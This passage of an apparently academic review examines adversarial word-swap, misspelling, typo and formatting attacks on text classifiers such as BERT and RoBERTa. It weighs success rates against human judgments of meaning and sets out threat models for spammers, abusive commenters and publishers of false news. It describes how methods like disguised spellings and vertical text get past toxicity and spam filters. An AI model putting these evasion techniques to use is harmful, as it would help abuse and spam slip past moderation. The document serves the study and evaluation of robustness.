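| 0.8 | 0.90 | 11.09% | 87% |

No row in the table gives BERT's true accuracy on harmless rewording, because every fixed threshold lets through some swaps that people reject and excludes some that people accept. Lowering the threshold reduces the second error but increases the first. Hauser and colleagues raise this objection against Morris and colleagues, who chose thresholds where people agreed on average and so discarded every good swap with a lower score.

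The 5.3% success rate on Yelp therefore probably underestimates how often a meaning-preserving attack exists. Morris and colleagues also set the word threshold by asking about words without context, although a pair that matches poorly in general can work well in a particular sentence.

Herel and colleagues built a better similarity score by averaging the vectors from seven small classifiers trained on labelled texts, including Yelp reviews and film reviews. With this encoder, changing "so good" to "so bad" gave a cosine similarity of 0.63, while changing it to "so tasty" gave 0.95.

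They then ran TextFooler against RoBERTa and asked five people whether the original and edited texts had similar meanings. The "real" success rate counts only attacks where people judged the meanings similar.

| Texts | Encoder | Success rate | "Real" success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | TextFooler's usual encoder | 90.5% | 7.2% |
| Yelp | Encoder by Herel and colleagues | 87.4% | 36.7% |
| Film-review sentences | TextFooler's usual encoder | 96.4% | 41.5% |
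| Film-review sentences | Encoder by Herel and colleagues | 89.0% | 61.4% |

On Yelp, the better encoder barely changed the ordinary success rate but raised the "real" success rate fivefold. TextFooler stops at the first edit that fools the classifier, even if a better one is available. When the score rules out a bad edit, the search continues and sometimes finds a good one. Throwing out bad texts only after the attack has finished therefore understates how many reviews have a valid adversarial example.

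The 36.7% is uncertain. People judged only 100 pairs for each row, with instructions to ignore typos and poor grammar. The encoder's training on Yelp and film reviews may also help it on these texts. On a set of tweets labelled as offensive or not, the improvement was smaller, from 20.4% to 30.7%.

### What readers notice without seeing the original

A reader of an online review has no original to compare it with. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, tested this situation with 378 participants and more than 3,000 texts. The edited texts were film and Yelp reviews from nine attacks that had fooled DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT.

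Each participant first saw five edited and five original texts in random order. They labelled each one as positive or negative and decided whether a person had written it or a computer had altered it. They later saw other edited texts beside their originals and rated how well each edited text kept the original meaning, from 1 for "no" to 4 for "yes".

| Texts | Given the correct label | Suspected of alteration | Meaning preserved (1 to 4) |
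|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 88.8% | 21.4% | – |
| All nine attacks | 71.9% | 60.3% | 2.11 |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% | 2.47 |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% | 2.09 |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 63.9% | 2.07 |
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% | 1.7 |

People mislabelled 28% of the edited texts, but they also mislabelled 11% of the originals, so not all of the 28% were invalid. For TextFooler, the error rate differed from that of the originals by less than three points, too little to distinguish from chance in this study.

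BAE's texts were among the least suspicious, but readers gave them the correct label only slightly more often than chance. This fits the way BAE works, since a word that suits the sentence can read smoothly and still reverse its meaning. A paper that reports only how natural the edited texts seem can therefore miss a change in meaning, which is the most serious problem with them.

A study by Morris and colleagues gives some independent support for TextFooler's suspicion rate. People judged 57% of TextFooler's MR sentences to be computer-altered, compared with about 19% of the originals. They could tell original sentences from edited ones 69.2% of the time with TextFooler and 58.8% with TFAdjusted, compared with 50% for guessing.

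Both studies told participants to look for computer alterations, so someone casually reading reviews would probably notice fewer. Dyrmishi and colleagues also chose roughly equal numbers of texts from each range of edit sizes, up to 40% of the words. This helped them study the effect of edit size, but their sample might contain a larger share of heavily edited texts than an attack normally produces. Participants were more suspicious of texts with a larger share of changed words, so the 60.3% may be too high for typical attacks.

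The texts had at most 50 words, about a third of the average length of Jin and colleagues' Yelp reviews. Odd words might be harder to notice in a longer review, but a longer review might also contain more of them. The study can't show which effect is stronger.

### How 4% and 86% can both be right

Hauser and colleagues found that about 4% of TextFooler's successful attacks preserved the text's meaning. In the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues, readers gave the correct label to 85.9% of such texts, and Jin and colleagues report 92% agreement between people's labels for original and edited MR sentences. These results are compatible because an edit can change a text's meaning without changing its label.

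Suppose a review complains that "the waiter was slow", and an attack changes "slow" to "rude". The meaning has changed, so the edit fails Hauser and colleagues' test. But the review is still negative, so a classifier that now calls it positive has made a mistake. Similarly, Dyrmishi and colleagues' participants usually labelled TextFooler's texts correctly but rated the preservation of meaning at only 2.47, between "somehow" and "almost".

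One earlier result agrees less well with this. The reviewers for AdvGLUE, the test set built from successful attacks, rejected 63% of the TextFooler sentences because fewer than four out of five people gave the original label. If each person independently chose the correct label 85.9% of the time, that rule would reject only about 15%. The difference is most likely because AdvGLUE kept only edits that fooled three models. An edit that reverses the sentiment should change the answer of any good classifier, so this filter keeps a larger share of invalid texts.

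BERT's accuracy on edited Yelp reviews depends heavily on the standard for deciding whether an edit preserves meaning. The table below applies the published results to BERT's drop from 97.0% to 6.6%. Most of those results come from other classifiers or shorter texts, so the accuracies in the table are only illustrations.

| What counts as a successful attack | Source of the estimate | BERT's accuracy on Yelp |
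|---|---|---|
| Any edit that TextFooler's own checks allow | Jin and colleagues | 6.6% |
| Readers still give the original label | Dyrmishi and colleagues | About 19% |
| People find the meaning similar, with the better encoder | Herel and colleagues | About 61% |
| People find the meaning similar, with the usual encoder | Herel and colleagues | About 90% |
| The edit passes the strict thresholds | Morris and colleagues | About 92% |
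| Every swap preserves the meaning | Hauser and colleagues | About 93% |

Showing that a sentiment classifier gives wrong answers requires only the label standard, and most of the accuracy drop remains under that standard. Showing that the classifier fails when people express the same opinion in other words requires the meaning standard, which removes much or nearly all of the drop. The suspicion rate is the relevant figure for claims that nobody would notice the edits, though whether an adversary needs to avoid suspicion depends on the threat model.

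The label standard is easy to apply to sentiment, because many different reviews share the same label, but harder when the label depends on details. Jin and colleagues give the example of a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. If the first sentence mentions a running kid, "a kid is running" follows from it, but "a girl is running" doesn't. Replacing "kid" with "girl" would hardly matter in a film review. In fake news detection, a changed name or number could make a true report false, so people need to check the facts in the edited article before labeling it.

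## Compare with edits made by people

TextFooler's edits come from a program that queries the classifier hundreds of times per review. Whether people's edits do similar damage depends on why they make them. A spammer wants to fool the classifier. Someone who writes "ign0rant" may be disguising an insult or just adding emphasis. Most people make typos and reword sentences without thinking about classifiers. Accuracy can drop sharply in one of these situations but not in the others, so the evidence for each should be assessed separately.

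### People who try to fool the classifier

*Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* directly tests people's deliberate attempts to fool a classifier. The researchers asked 43 crowd workers to each edit four IMDB film reviews. Two edited reviews were excluded for technical errors, leaving 170. The target was a RoBERTa classifier with a clean accuracy of 93.8%.

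The workers could replace single words but couldn't add or delete any. After submitting each version, they saw how the classifier's confidence had changed. The screen also highlighted the most influential words, which the researchers identified much as TextFooler does, with one query per word. The workers had to submit at least 15 versions of a review before moving on to the next.

They did some practice tasks first, and RoBERTa's error rate depended heavily on the rules.

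| Task | Texts that RoBERTa labelled wrongly |
|---|---|
| Write a new review that fools the classifier | 80% |
| Replace words in an existing review, with no other rules | 86% |
| Replace words but keep the meaning and the grammar | 48.8% |

The 86% is hard to interpret because the workers were free to reverse a review's sentiment. The rules on meaning and grammar removed nearly half of the successes. Academic researchers with language-processing experience also tried the last task and succeeded less often than the crowd workers.

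Even under those rules, the workers often changed the sentiment. Other people rated each text from 1 (very negative) to 5 (very positive), averaging between three and four ratings per text. Only 58% of the edited reviews that fooled RoBERTa still had their original sentiment. The researchers also ran four automatic attacks on the same 170 reviews, including SememePSO, which finds replacements in a database of basic units of meaning. Multiplying the success rate by the share of successful edits that kept the original sentiment gives the share of all attempts that produced a real error.

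| Who edited the review | Fooled RoBERTa | Of those, kept the sentiment | Real errors per 100 attempts | Queries per real error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48.8% | 58% | 28 | 10.9 |
| TextFooler | 99.4% | 93% | 92 | 515 |
| BAE | 43.0% | 82% | 35 | 293 |
| Genetic attack | 38.2% | 86% | 33 | 3,558 |
| SememePSO | 100% | 82% | 82 | 140,956 |

If only real errors count, RoBERTa still classifies about 72% of the reviews correctly when people edit them, compared with about 8% when TextFooler does. The margin of error for the human result is about seven points, so people lowered accuracy about as much as BAE and the genetic attack did, but far less than TextFooler.

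The 28% is also approximate because the researchers dropped 80 texts with an average rating of exactly 3, which is neither positive nor negative. People's successful edits moved the rating by 1.15 points on average, compared with less than half a point for each automatic attack, so many of the dropped texts may have been edited by people. If those texts count as having lost their sentiment, the true figure is below 28%.

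One edited review shows how a text can keep its sentiment even when a word swap changes its meaning. The reviewer recommends a film as a cure for insomnia and calls it one of the "dullest" they have seen. TextFooler changed "dullest" to "neatest", and RoBERTa's prediction changed to positive. A crowd worker changed "dullest" to "simplest" and made several other swaps, such as "difficulty resting" for "trouble sleeping", and RoBERTa misclassified that version too. People still rated both versions as very negative, because the rest of the review makes the reviewer's opinion obvious.

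### What 10.9 queries leaves out

People needed 10.9 queries on average to find a real error, not counting the queries used to highlight words. If the reviews were about as long as the IMDB average of 215 words, highlighting would have taken at least another 215 queries per review, for a total of about 226. That is less than half of TextFooler's 515, which includes the queries it uses to rank words, but not far below BAE's 293.

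The workers also stopped much earlier than the programs. Their failed attempts averaged 17.5 queries, only slightly more than the required 15 versions, while TextFooler used 1,821 queries on the one review where it failed. More persistent people might have found more errors. The researchers note that nobody could realistically ask a person to try thousands of versions, and they suggest limiting the programs to as many tries as people get.

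The workers made fewer queries but didn't take less time. They averaged 111 minutes over their four reviews, or about 28 minutes per review, although the times varied so widely that some workers may have taken long breaks.

People can therefore find real errors in a RoBERTa classifier with a few guided tries, but they fail on most reviews. The workers were beginners, but they had more help than most outsiders would, since they saw both the confidence scores and the influential words. The experiment covered only one classifier and one kind of text. People would probably do worse without the scores, and might do better if they could rewrite whole sentences.

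### Which words people replaced

*Identifying Human Strategies for Generating Word-Level Adversarial Examples* (Mozes, Kleinberg and Griffin, 2022) examines the same edits more closely, but only in texts that had kept their sentiment.

People chose much more common replacement words than the programs did. Mozes and colleagues measured the gap in log frequency between each original word and its replacement, which averaged 0.6 for people and 2.5 for TextFooler. In ordinary frequencies, a typical human replacement was about half as common in the training reviews as the original, while a typical TextFooler replacement was about a twelfth as common. This matters because, as Hauser and colleagues found, much of TextFooler's success depends on rare words, and a classifier can learn to handle those. People's replacements still caused a few errors, even though the words were fairly ordinary.

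The human replacements were also closer in meaning to the original words than those of TextFooler, BAE or SememePSO. The average cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) between the vectors of the original and replacement words was 0.47 for people, 0.57 for TextFooler and 0.69 for BAE. It was 0.52 for the human edits that fooled RoBERTa and 0.44 for those that failed. Closer synonyms were therefore less likely to fool RoBERTa, which fits the large drop in success once the workers had to follow rules.

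About 23% of the words people replaced appear in a standard list of positive and negative words, compared with about 20% for TextFooler. Edits that replaced influential words tended to work better, but the correlation was weak (0.26), and people didn't clearly start with those words. After about the sixth version, further changes had little effect on RoBERTa's confidence, so more single-word swaps might not have raised people's success rate much.

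### Spellings people use to disguise words

People online often keep a word but change its spelling. In *Perturbations in the Wild*, Le, Lee and colleagues (2022) collected such spellings and used them in an attack called ANTHRO. They started with more than 18 million texts from Twitter, Reddit, Wikipedia, news comments and search queries, and chose sources with a lot of abuse because they expected to find many disguised words there.

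ANTHRO finds different spellings of a word by comparing how they sound, using an extended version of Soundex, an old code for matching surnames. Soundex keeps a word's first letter, drops the vowels and converts the remaining consonants to digits, so "Smith" and "Smyth" both become S530. Le and colleagues made the code treat lookalike characters such as "0" and "O" as the same. In their experiments they also kept the first two letters instead of one, and accepted a spelling only if it differed from the original word by at most one character. "Demokrats" therefore counts as a version of "democrats".

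This method produced more than 600,000 spellings that people had typed. But it can't separate deliberate disguises from typos, since someone who types "presodent" probably hit the wrong key.

The attack still relies on an automatic search much like TextFooler's, but it uses the collected spellings instead of synonyms. People supplied the spellings, but no person chose which ones to combine in a given sentence.

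Le and colleagues ran ANTHRO against BERT and RoBERTa classifiers trained to recognise toxic comments, hate speech and cyberbullying. They took 200 texts from each dataset, repeated the test three times with different samples, and counted an attack as successful if it made the classifier label an abusive text as harmless. They compared ANTHRO with three attacks that alter characters by fixed rules. TextBugger mostly imitates typos, DeepWordBug uses lookalike characters, and VIPER adds accents. The table shows success rates averaged over the three datasets. "Cleaned" means that software first removed accents, replaced lookalike characters and corrected the spelling.

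| Attack | BERT | RoBERTa | BERT, cleaned | RoBERTa, cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANTHRO | 75% | 85% | 63% | 84% |
| TextBugger | 83% | 79% | 69% | 64% |
| DeepWordBug | 58% | 44% | 2% | 2% |
| VIPER | 7% | nearly 100% | 11% | 11% |

ANTHRO's human spellings did better than TextBugger's machine-made ones against RoBERTa, but worse against BERT. This is partly because this version of BERT ignores capital letters and RoBERTa doesn't, so a spelling like "democRATs" can fool only RoBERTa.

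Human spellings are harder to undo than rule-based ones. Cleaning the text almost completely stopped DeepWordBug and VIPER, because a program can reverse a fixed rule. The spelling corrector alone lowered TextBugger's average success rate by 14.7 points, but lowered the rate for ANTHRO, which uses human spellings, by only 7.5.

The higher success rates in the paper's abstract, about 83% on BERT and 91% on RoBERTa, come from ANTHRO-β, a combined attack that can use either the collected spellings or TextBugger's machine-made ones. They therefore don't measure how well human spellings work alone.

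### Human spellings do far less damage at random

A test on Perspective API, a commercial service that detects toxic comments, shows how much searching for damaging edits adds to the drop. Le and colleagues replaced randomly chosen words in 200 toxic comments with spellings that people had used. The service's score fell from 0.95 to 0.90 with 25% of each comment altered, and to 0.82 with 50% altered. ANTHRO-β, which searches for the most damaging spellings, reduced the score to 0.12.

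The paper calls this score precision, which normally means the share of flagged texts that are toxic. But if all 200 comments were toxic, precision would always be 1, because every flagged comment would be toxic. The score is more likely the share of toxic comments that the service still flagged.

On that reading, altering half of the words at random let 13 more comments in every 100 through, while the search let 83 more through. The comparison is imperfect because ANTHRO-β could also use machine-made spellings and may have altered a different share of the words. It is still strong evidence that a filter can handle the usual ways people disguise words fairly well, yet fail when someone searches for the spellings it handles worst.

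### How readers judged the disguised spellings

Le and colleagues showed people an original comment with two edited versions, one from ANTHRO and one from TextBugger, and asked which kept the meaning better and which looked more like human writing. They used only comments on which both attacks had fooled BERT. On a scale where 0.5 means no preference and 1 means everyone preferred ANTHRO, ANTHRO scored 0.82 for meaning and 0.71 for human-likeness among crowd workers, and 0.75 and 0.70 among professional annotators.

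Annotators said that "dummb" is still recognisable as "dumb", while TextBugger's "dub" is a different word. They also said that "gaarbage" looks like a careless spelling of "garbage", while "garage" changes the meaning of the sentence. Some annotators had seen ANTHRO's spellings on Reddit or YouTube.

These ratings show only which version people preferred, and a reader could prefer one version even if both were bad. We therefore can't tell from them how many of ANTHRO's texts kept their meaning, or compare them with the validity rates for word swaps.

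### Training on disguised spellings

Le and colleagues then trained BERT on disguised spellings they had extracted from a separate collection of 34 million news comments. ANTHRO's success rate fell from 72% to 41% on toxic comments, from 82% to 30% on hate speech and from 71% to 35% on cyberbullying. The trained classifier's score also stayed fairly steady when the spellings were random, unlike Perspective API's.

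The protection was much weaker when the attack could also use machine-made typos. ANTHRO-β succeeded on 72% of the toxic comments and 67% of the cyberbullying texts, down from 82% and 88%. A second defence, a small network that uses only the sound of each word, cut ANTHRO's success rate to between 2% and 15%. ANTHRO-β succeeded against that network on 86% of the toxic comments and 92% of the cyberbullying texts, because many machine-made typos change how a word sounds. Training on people's spellings therefore helps with those spellings but doesn't make a classifier robust to misspelling in general.

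### Random typos and small changes

When writers aren't trying to fool the classifier, the relevant test is one that chooses edits without using the classifier's output. Moradi and Samwald (2021) ran such a test with 14 kinds of random edit in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations*. The next table gives the accuracy of the large versions of BERT and RoBERTa on film-review sentences after at most one edit per sentence.

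| Random edit | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.2% | 94.0% |
| Add a letter | 77.1% | 79.3% |
| Hit a neighbouring key | 75.5% | 75.1% |
| Use a common misspelling | 62.0% | 64.0% |
| Repeat a word | 87.6% | 90.1% |
| Use the wrong singular or plural verb | 88.2% | 88.7% |
| Change the tense of a verb | 90.1% | 88.6% |
| Replace words with synonyms | 67.5% | 74.2% |

BERT lost an average of 17.4 points and RoBERTa 18.4 across all seven kinds of spelling and capitalisation change. On a set of questions sorted by type, they lost 15.8 and 17.1 points. Small grammatical slips caused much smaller losses.

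In a separate check, 20 people compared edited texts with the originals. They found 94% of the texts with altered characters, repeated words or changed verbs understandable and unchanged in meaning. Only 39% of the texts with deleted words, words replaced by synonyms, negations or changed word order were still meaningful and consistent with the original label. Moradi and Samwald therefore checked the synonym edits by hand before testing the classifiers on them, and kept 200 per dataset. With so few texts, the margin of error for BERT's 67.5% is about six points.

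The synonym result is also weak evidence about ordinary rewording. The replacements came from WordNet, and in a question about golf balls they changed "diameter" to "diam" and "golf" to "golf game". A person rewording the question is unlikely to write that. None of the experiments described here asked people to reword texts without a classifier in mind, so they don't measure how ordinary rewording affects accuracy.

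A single typo may not be enough to lower BERT's accuracy by 17 points. Allowing up to four spelling edits instead of one increased the loss only from 17.4 to 21.3 points. If typos caused the whole loss, allowing three more should usually do more damage than that, since each has a new chance of hitting an important word. Some sentences may be so fragile that any typo breaks them, but some of the loss may also come from another difference between the edited and unedited test sets. The paper's description of the data is also puzzling, because it lists five sentiment labels, from very negative to very positive, but accuracies above 90% look more like results for two.

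### The same typos, scored in two ways

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2023) provide the best comparison between ordinary and worst-case edits in *From Adversarial Arms Race to Model-centric Evaluation*. They made at least 100 edited versions of each of 1,000 texts and scored the same classifier in two ways. The average score is the share of a text's versions that the classifier labels correctly, averaged over all the texts. The worst-case score is the share of texts for which the classifier labels every version correctly.

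These results are for random typos in film-review sentences, tested on the smaller version of RoBERTa. The typos were placed without feedback from the classifier.

| Share of characters edited | Average score | Worst-case score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.3% | 95.3% |
| 5% | 90.1% | 35.5% |
| 10% | 84.5% | 13.5% |
| 30% | 65.5% | 0.4% |

With 5% of the characters edited, random typos lower RoBERTa's accuracy by 5.2 points on average. Scoring each text by the worst of its 100 or more versions lowers it by 59.8 points. The texts, typos and classifier are the same, so the difference comes entirely from the scoring rule. Quoting the worst-case figure of 35.5% as RoBERTa's accuracy on text with typos therefore overstates the drop more than tenfold.

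Three annotators checked 50 of the edited texts that fooled the classifier at each level. They judged 96% valid with 5% of the characters edited, 94% with 10%, and only 26% with 30%, so the bottom row of the table shows little about typos that people can still read.

Edits other than typos also caused larger losses in the worst case than on average. Chen and colleagues tested 11 kinds of edit on these sentences, including lookalike characters, synonyms and changes in sentence structure. At the lowest level of editing, RoBERTa lost between 0.2 and 13.2 points on average and between 5.1 and 71.9 points in the worst case, depending on the kind of edit. The figures for synonyms are less trustworthy, because annotators judged only 44% of the successful synonym edits valid even at that level.

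The errors were also concentrated in certain texts. If every version of every text had a one in ten chance of being misclassified, almost no text would be classified correctly in all 100 versions, but 35.5% were.

Chen and colleagues also used the classifier's confidence scores to choose important words for the typos. With 5% of the characters edited, the average score fell to 71.7%, a loss more than four times as large as with random placement. The worst-case score, however, was 66.3%, much better than the 35.5% for random placement. They suggest that restricting the typos to a few important words left fewer versions to try.

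### Random edits beside a searched attack

The next table compares these results with those of Wang and Lin's TextFooler attack on the same kind of film-review sentences. The studies used different copies of RoBERTa, and TextFooler swaps words instead of making typos, so only the two rows from Chen and colleagues are strictly comparable with each other.

| What happened to the sentences | Source | Accuracy | Points lost |
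|---|---|---|---|
| Random typos, average result | Chen and colleagues | 95.3% to 90.1% | 5.2 |
| At most one random spelling or capitalisation change | Moradi and Samwald | 94.0% to 75.6% | 18.4 |
| Random typos, worst of at least 100 versions | Chen and colleagues | 95.3% to 35.5% | 59.8 |
| TextFooler's search for synonyms | Wang and Lin | 93.8% to 7.8% | 86.0 |

At the 5% level, a 100-character sentence gets five random typos, so Chen and colleagues usually made more edits than Moradi and Samwald, but they found less than a third of the accuracy loss. They also used a smaller RoBERTa, which was consistently less robust than the larger one in their own tests, so classifier size can't explain the gap. Given the doubts about the one-typo result, the smaller loss is more believable. Even the larger loss is far smaller than a fall to below 10% accuracy.

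### Typos and newer language models

Recent studies of typos mostly test language models on answering questions and solving problems, and less often on assigning labels. *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors* (2026), for example, uses three sets of Japanese questions. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) adds up to 16 typos to texts that each model had handled correctly. Larger models lost some accuracy, though less than smaller ones.

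In *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested 18 open models from the Gemma, Qwen and OLMo families in up to 12 languages. The tests included one labelling task, judging whether one sentence follows from another. With typos in 10% of the words, the Qwen models' accuracy on this task hardly changed. Even with typos in 70% of the words, the OLMo models lost less than ten points, although their training data was mostly English.

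Accuracy fell more on other tasks. On multiple-choice questions about a passage, the Qwen models dropped from just over 50% to about 45% with typos in 10% of the words. On maths problems, they dropped from around 40% to around 27% with typos in 70% of the words. These results don't cover sentiment or toxicity, and Zhao and colleagues didn't search for the most damaging typos, so the results can't be used to estimate worst-case accuracy on the same models.

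Zhao and colleagues also imitated real typing more carefully than most. Their program picks neighbouring keys from each language's keyboard layout, puts more typos in long words and towards the ends of words, and swaps two letters only if they are typed with different hands. It leaves numbers alone, which is slightly less realistic but keeps the typos from changing the answer to a maths problem. People judged about ten of 15 English sentences with these typos to be natural, compared with about five of 15 when the program ignored the keyboard. The models also performed better on the natural typos, possibly because their training data contained similar ones. A test that scatters random letters through a text may therefore overstate the harm from ordinary typos.

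## Match the test to a real adversary

People who make typos aren't trying to fool a classifier. When someone is trying, the damage depends on their goals and abilities. Few real people have as much access to a classifier as TextFooler's adversary. We can judge whether BERT's 6.6% accuracy is relevant to a spam filter by writing down the test's threat model and a spammer's, then comparing them.

### A short form for a threat model

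Six entries cover most of what matters for a text classifier. The last column fills them in for the TextFooler experiment on Yelp.

| Entry | What to write down | TextFooler against BERT on Yelp |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Which wrong label the adversary wants, and why | Any wrong label |
| Reader | Who must still understand or believe the text | Nobody in particular; similarity scores stand in for a reader |
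| Feedback | What the adversary sees after each try | The classifier's confidence |
| Tries | How many versions the adversary can submit | No limit; 827 per review on average |
| Cost of failure | What the adversary loses when a try fails | Nothing |
| Human review | Whether a person checks the text | No |

The next table fills in the same form for four kinds of writer. The entries are plausible typical cases, and details will vary between platforms.

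| Writer | Goal | Reader | Feedback | Tries | Cost of failure | Human review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spammer | Get spam labelled as normal email | A recipient who might respond | Whether a test message reaches the inbox | Many | A blocked address | Rare before delivery |
| Abusive commenter | Get abuse labelled as harmless | The target and other users | Whether the comment appears | A few, or dozens | A deleted comment or a ban | Likely if users report it |
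| Publisher of false news | Get a false story labelled as credible | People who must believe it | Unclear and often late | A few per story | A lost account, or a story that is out of date | Possible, by moderators or fact-checkers |
| Film reviewer | None evident | Other filmgoers | Usually none | One | None | No particular reason for it |

Most of the experiments use film and restaurant reviews, but someone who writes a scathing review gains nothing if a program labels it positive. Someone who wants a bad film to look popular can write a positive review instead. Gilmer and colleagues point out that if an adversary has an easier way to reach the goal that doesn't require a labelling error, an experiment about labelling errors may be missing something important.

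A seller who posts fake reviews has a motive to fool a classifier that separates genuine reviews from fake ones. Tests on classifiers that label reviews positive or negative can't show how well that classifier would resist the seller's edits.

Attacks on film reviews can still be useful for purposes other than security. In *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022) list three: testing how a model handles varied input, explaining its decisions, and producing extra training data. They object when researchers draw conclusions about security from experiments suited to those purposes.

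### What the adversary may write

Gilmer and colleagues ask researchers who choose a set of rules for security reasons to give at least one convincing real case where those rules apply. They distinguish five kinds of rule about what an adversary may submit. Their examples are mostly images, video and sound, so the last column of the table below applies the rules to text.

| Rule | Starting point | Limit | Who might fit |
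|---|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable change | A given text | People can't detect any change | None of the four writers above |
| Content-preserving change | A given text | The content stays the same | A spammer with one fixed message |
| Non-suspicious input | Any text | People take it for a genuine text | Someone posting fake reviews |
| Content-constrained input | Any text | It carries a particular kind of content | An abusive commenter |
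| Unconstrained input | Any text | None | Someone who only wants to cause errors |

A publisher of false news has to meet two of these limits, because the article must both contain the false claim and look genuine.

TextFooler starts from a given text and swaps single words. An abusive commenter has far more options, because they can write a completely new insult. A filter that withstands TextFooler may therefore still fail against a person. A filter may also fail against TextFooler even though no real commenter would search as hard for a wording that gets past it.

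The reader's interests also affect how subtle an edit has to be. Gilmer and colleagues describe someone who illegally streams a boxing match and must get past software that recognises copyrighted video. The viewers want to watch the match, so they accept cropping and other obvious changes. Someone who posts a compromising picture to harass a person has a neutral audience, but the picture must still clearly show that person. Neither adversary needs to hide the changes from people.

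### Do the edits have to be subtle?

Many researchers assume that adversarial examples must be hard for people to notice. Raina and Gales treat this as a necessary condition. The 2019 survey *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* requires practical attacks to be unnoticeable and grammatical, partly because grammar-checking software can detect invalid words and syntax errors. That reason is weak for a comment section, where a filter that rejected every misspelling would also reject many harmless comments.

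Chen and colleagues argue that someone sending an offensive message wants to get it past the filter and still convey the offence, so the number of changes doesn't matter as long as the message remains clear. They compare a real attempt to disguise an obscene sentence with an edit by PWWS, the attack that takes synonyms from WordNet. The real attempt split one word and added some unrelated ones, while PWWS changed "toaster" to "wassailer" and "place" to "topographic". The real attempt looks cruder but preserves the sentence much better.

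They therefore treat fooling the filter, preserving the harmful meaning and using few queries as an attack's main goals, and small changes and good writing as secondary. On this view, a test that allows only subtle edits understates the threat because it excludes the easiest attacks.

Dyrmishi and colleagues argue that an effective attack on the many systems that interact with people must produce text that keeps the relevant meaning and seems to come from a person. In their examples, an attack fails when hate speech no longer comes across as hateful, or when awkward vocabulary and grammar make a phishing email suspicious. Tonni, Faustini and Dras (2024), in *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans*, add the example of reviews that must fool both a filter and the people who read them. They also point out that cybersecurity courses teach people to look for errors in suspicious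 emails.

The two sides disagree less than their general statements suggest. The hate speech example is about lost meaning, which Chen and colleagues also count as a failure. Only the phishing example requires natural writing, and Chen and colleagues accept that spam and fake news work better when fluent.

Chen and colleagues are right about abusive commenters, since an insult with odd spelling is still an insult, but Dyrmishi and colleagues are right about publishers of false news, because readers who suspect a computer wrote an article are less likely to believe it. Which view applies to spammers depends on the message. A crude advertisement can work if a few recipients respond, but an email that pretends to come from a bank has to look as if a bank wrote it.

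None of these adversaries needs the edited text to resemble an earlier version, so limiting the number of changed words is at best a rough substitute for checking whether the final text achieves the adversary's goal.

Even when a text has to look natural, average suspicion rates can understate what an adversary could do. Tonni and colleagues give examples of TextFooler edits, each judged by ten people. When the attack changed "something really rather special" to "something really rather singular", one of the ten thought a computer had altered the text, the same number as for the original. When it changed "paper thin supporting characters" to "paper lean favours qualities", seven did. A publisher can read the edited versions and use only those that sound right, though this takes time and leaves fewer successful edits.

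### A large drop from an obvious edit

*VertAttack* (2024) shows how effective an attack can be when its edits are obvious. The attack finds the words the classifier relies on most and writes them vertically, one letter per line. People can read down the page, but the classifier receives the letters as separate fragments.

The experiments used five datasets and up to four classifiers, including BERT and RoBERTa. Accuracy ranged from 81% to 95% on clean text and from 1% to 36% under attack. RoBERTa's accuracy on the film-review sentences in SST2 fell from 94% to 13%.

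Crowd workers then labelled 100 of the edited film reviews as positive or negative, with three people judging each one. Nobody had told them to read vertically. The majority label was correct for 77% of the edited reviews and 81% of the originals. With only 100 reviews, the four-point difference could be due to chance.

This edit is easy to notice, so a study that required subtlety would have excluded it. It suits the abusive commenter much better than the publisher of false news. The paper also tested the attack on 260 offensive texts, where it reduced the accuracy of three classifiers from 77–78% to about 1% or less.

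Whether the attack would work on a real website depends on the layout, because some sites remove extra spaces and line breaks, which would make the text hard to read. A program that reassembled the vertical words almost completely restored accuracy on film reviews, to between 84% and 87%. A modified attack then reduced it to about 40%.

In *Using Punctuation as an Adversarial Attack on Deep Learning Based NLP Systems*, Formento, Foo and colleagues (2023) tested a less striking edit, inserting punctuation marks inside words. This reduced BERT's accuracy on single-sentence film reviews from 83.8% to 17.4%. Any reader could see the marks, but the edited texts had the maximum similarity score of 1, so no similarity constraint would have rejected them. Grammar checking didn't stop the attack either.

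### Results on spam, abuse and false news

Chen and colleagues assembled ten datasets, named Advbench, to test attacks where an adversary has a motive. The datasets cover the detection of unreliable news, fake reviews, abuse, spam and sensitive information. They also built a simple attack, ROCKET, from tricks that real users employ, mainly small spelling changes and added unrelated words. ROCKET needs no language model and uses only the classifier's predicted label.

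The table gives the success rate for one dataset of each kind, with the average number of queries in brackets.

| Texts | Clean accuracy | TextFooler | BERT-Attack | ROCKET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News from trusted or untrusted sources | 99.2% | 0.4% (1,294) | 7.0% (3,967) | 7.2% (300) |
| Amazon reviews, verified or not | 92.1% | 9.0% (740) | 43.0% (1,625) | 38.7% (219) |
| Tweets, hateful or not | 95.7% | 10.4% (78) | 56.8% (139) | 72.4% (19) |
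| Emails, spam or not | 99.3% | 0.2% (962) | 2.2% (4,336) | 1.1% (60) |
| Company emails, sensitive or not | 96.3% | 23.9% (95) | 90.3% (141) | 84.5% (21) |

TextFooler made BERT mislabel about 93% of the Yelp reviews it had originally labelled correctly. The attack's highest success rate on any of the ten security datasets was 23.9%, and its rate on both spam datasets was 0.2% or lower. A large drop in accuracy on Yelp reviews is therefore poor evidence that the same attack would defeat a spam filter.

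The reason for the gap is less clear. TextFooler cut BERT's accuracy on Jin and colleagues' fake news articles to 19.3%, so false news isn't always hard to attack. Advbench takes its untrusted articles from only three sources, including the satirical newspaper The Onion, and its trusted articles from a news archive. A classifier may recognise a source's style from clues throughout an article, most of which would remain after a few words were replaced with synonyms. Differences in how the two teams ran the attack could also contribute to the gap.

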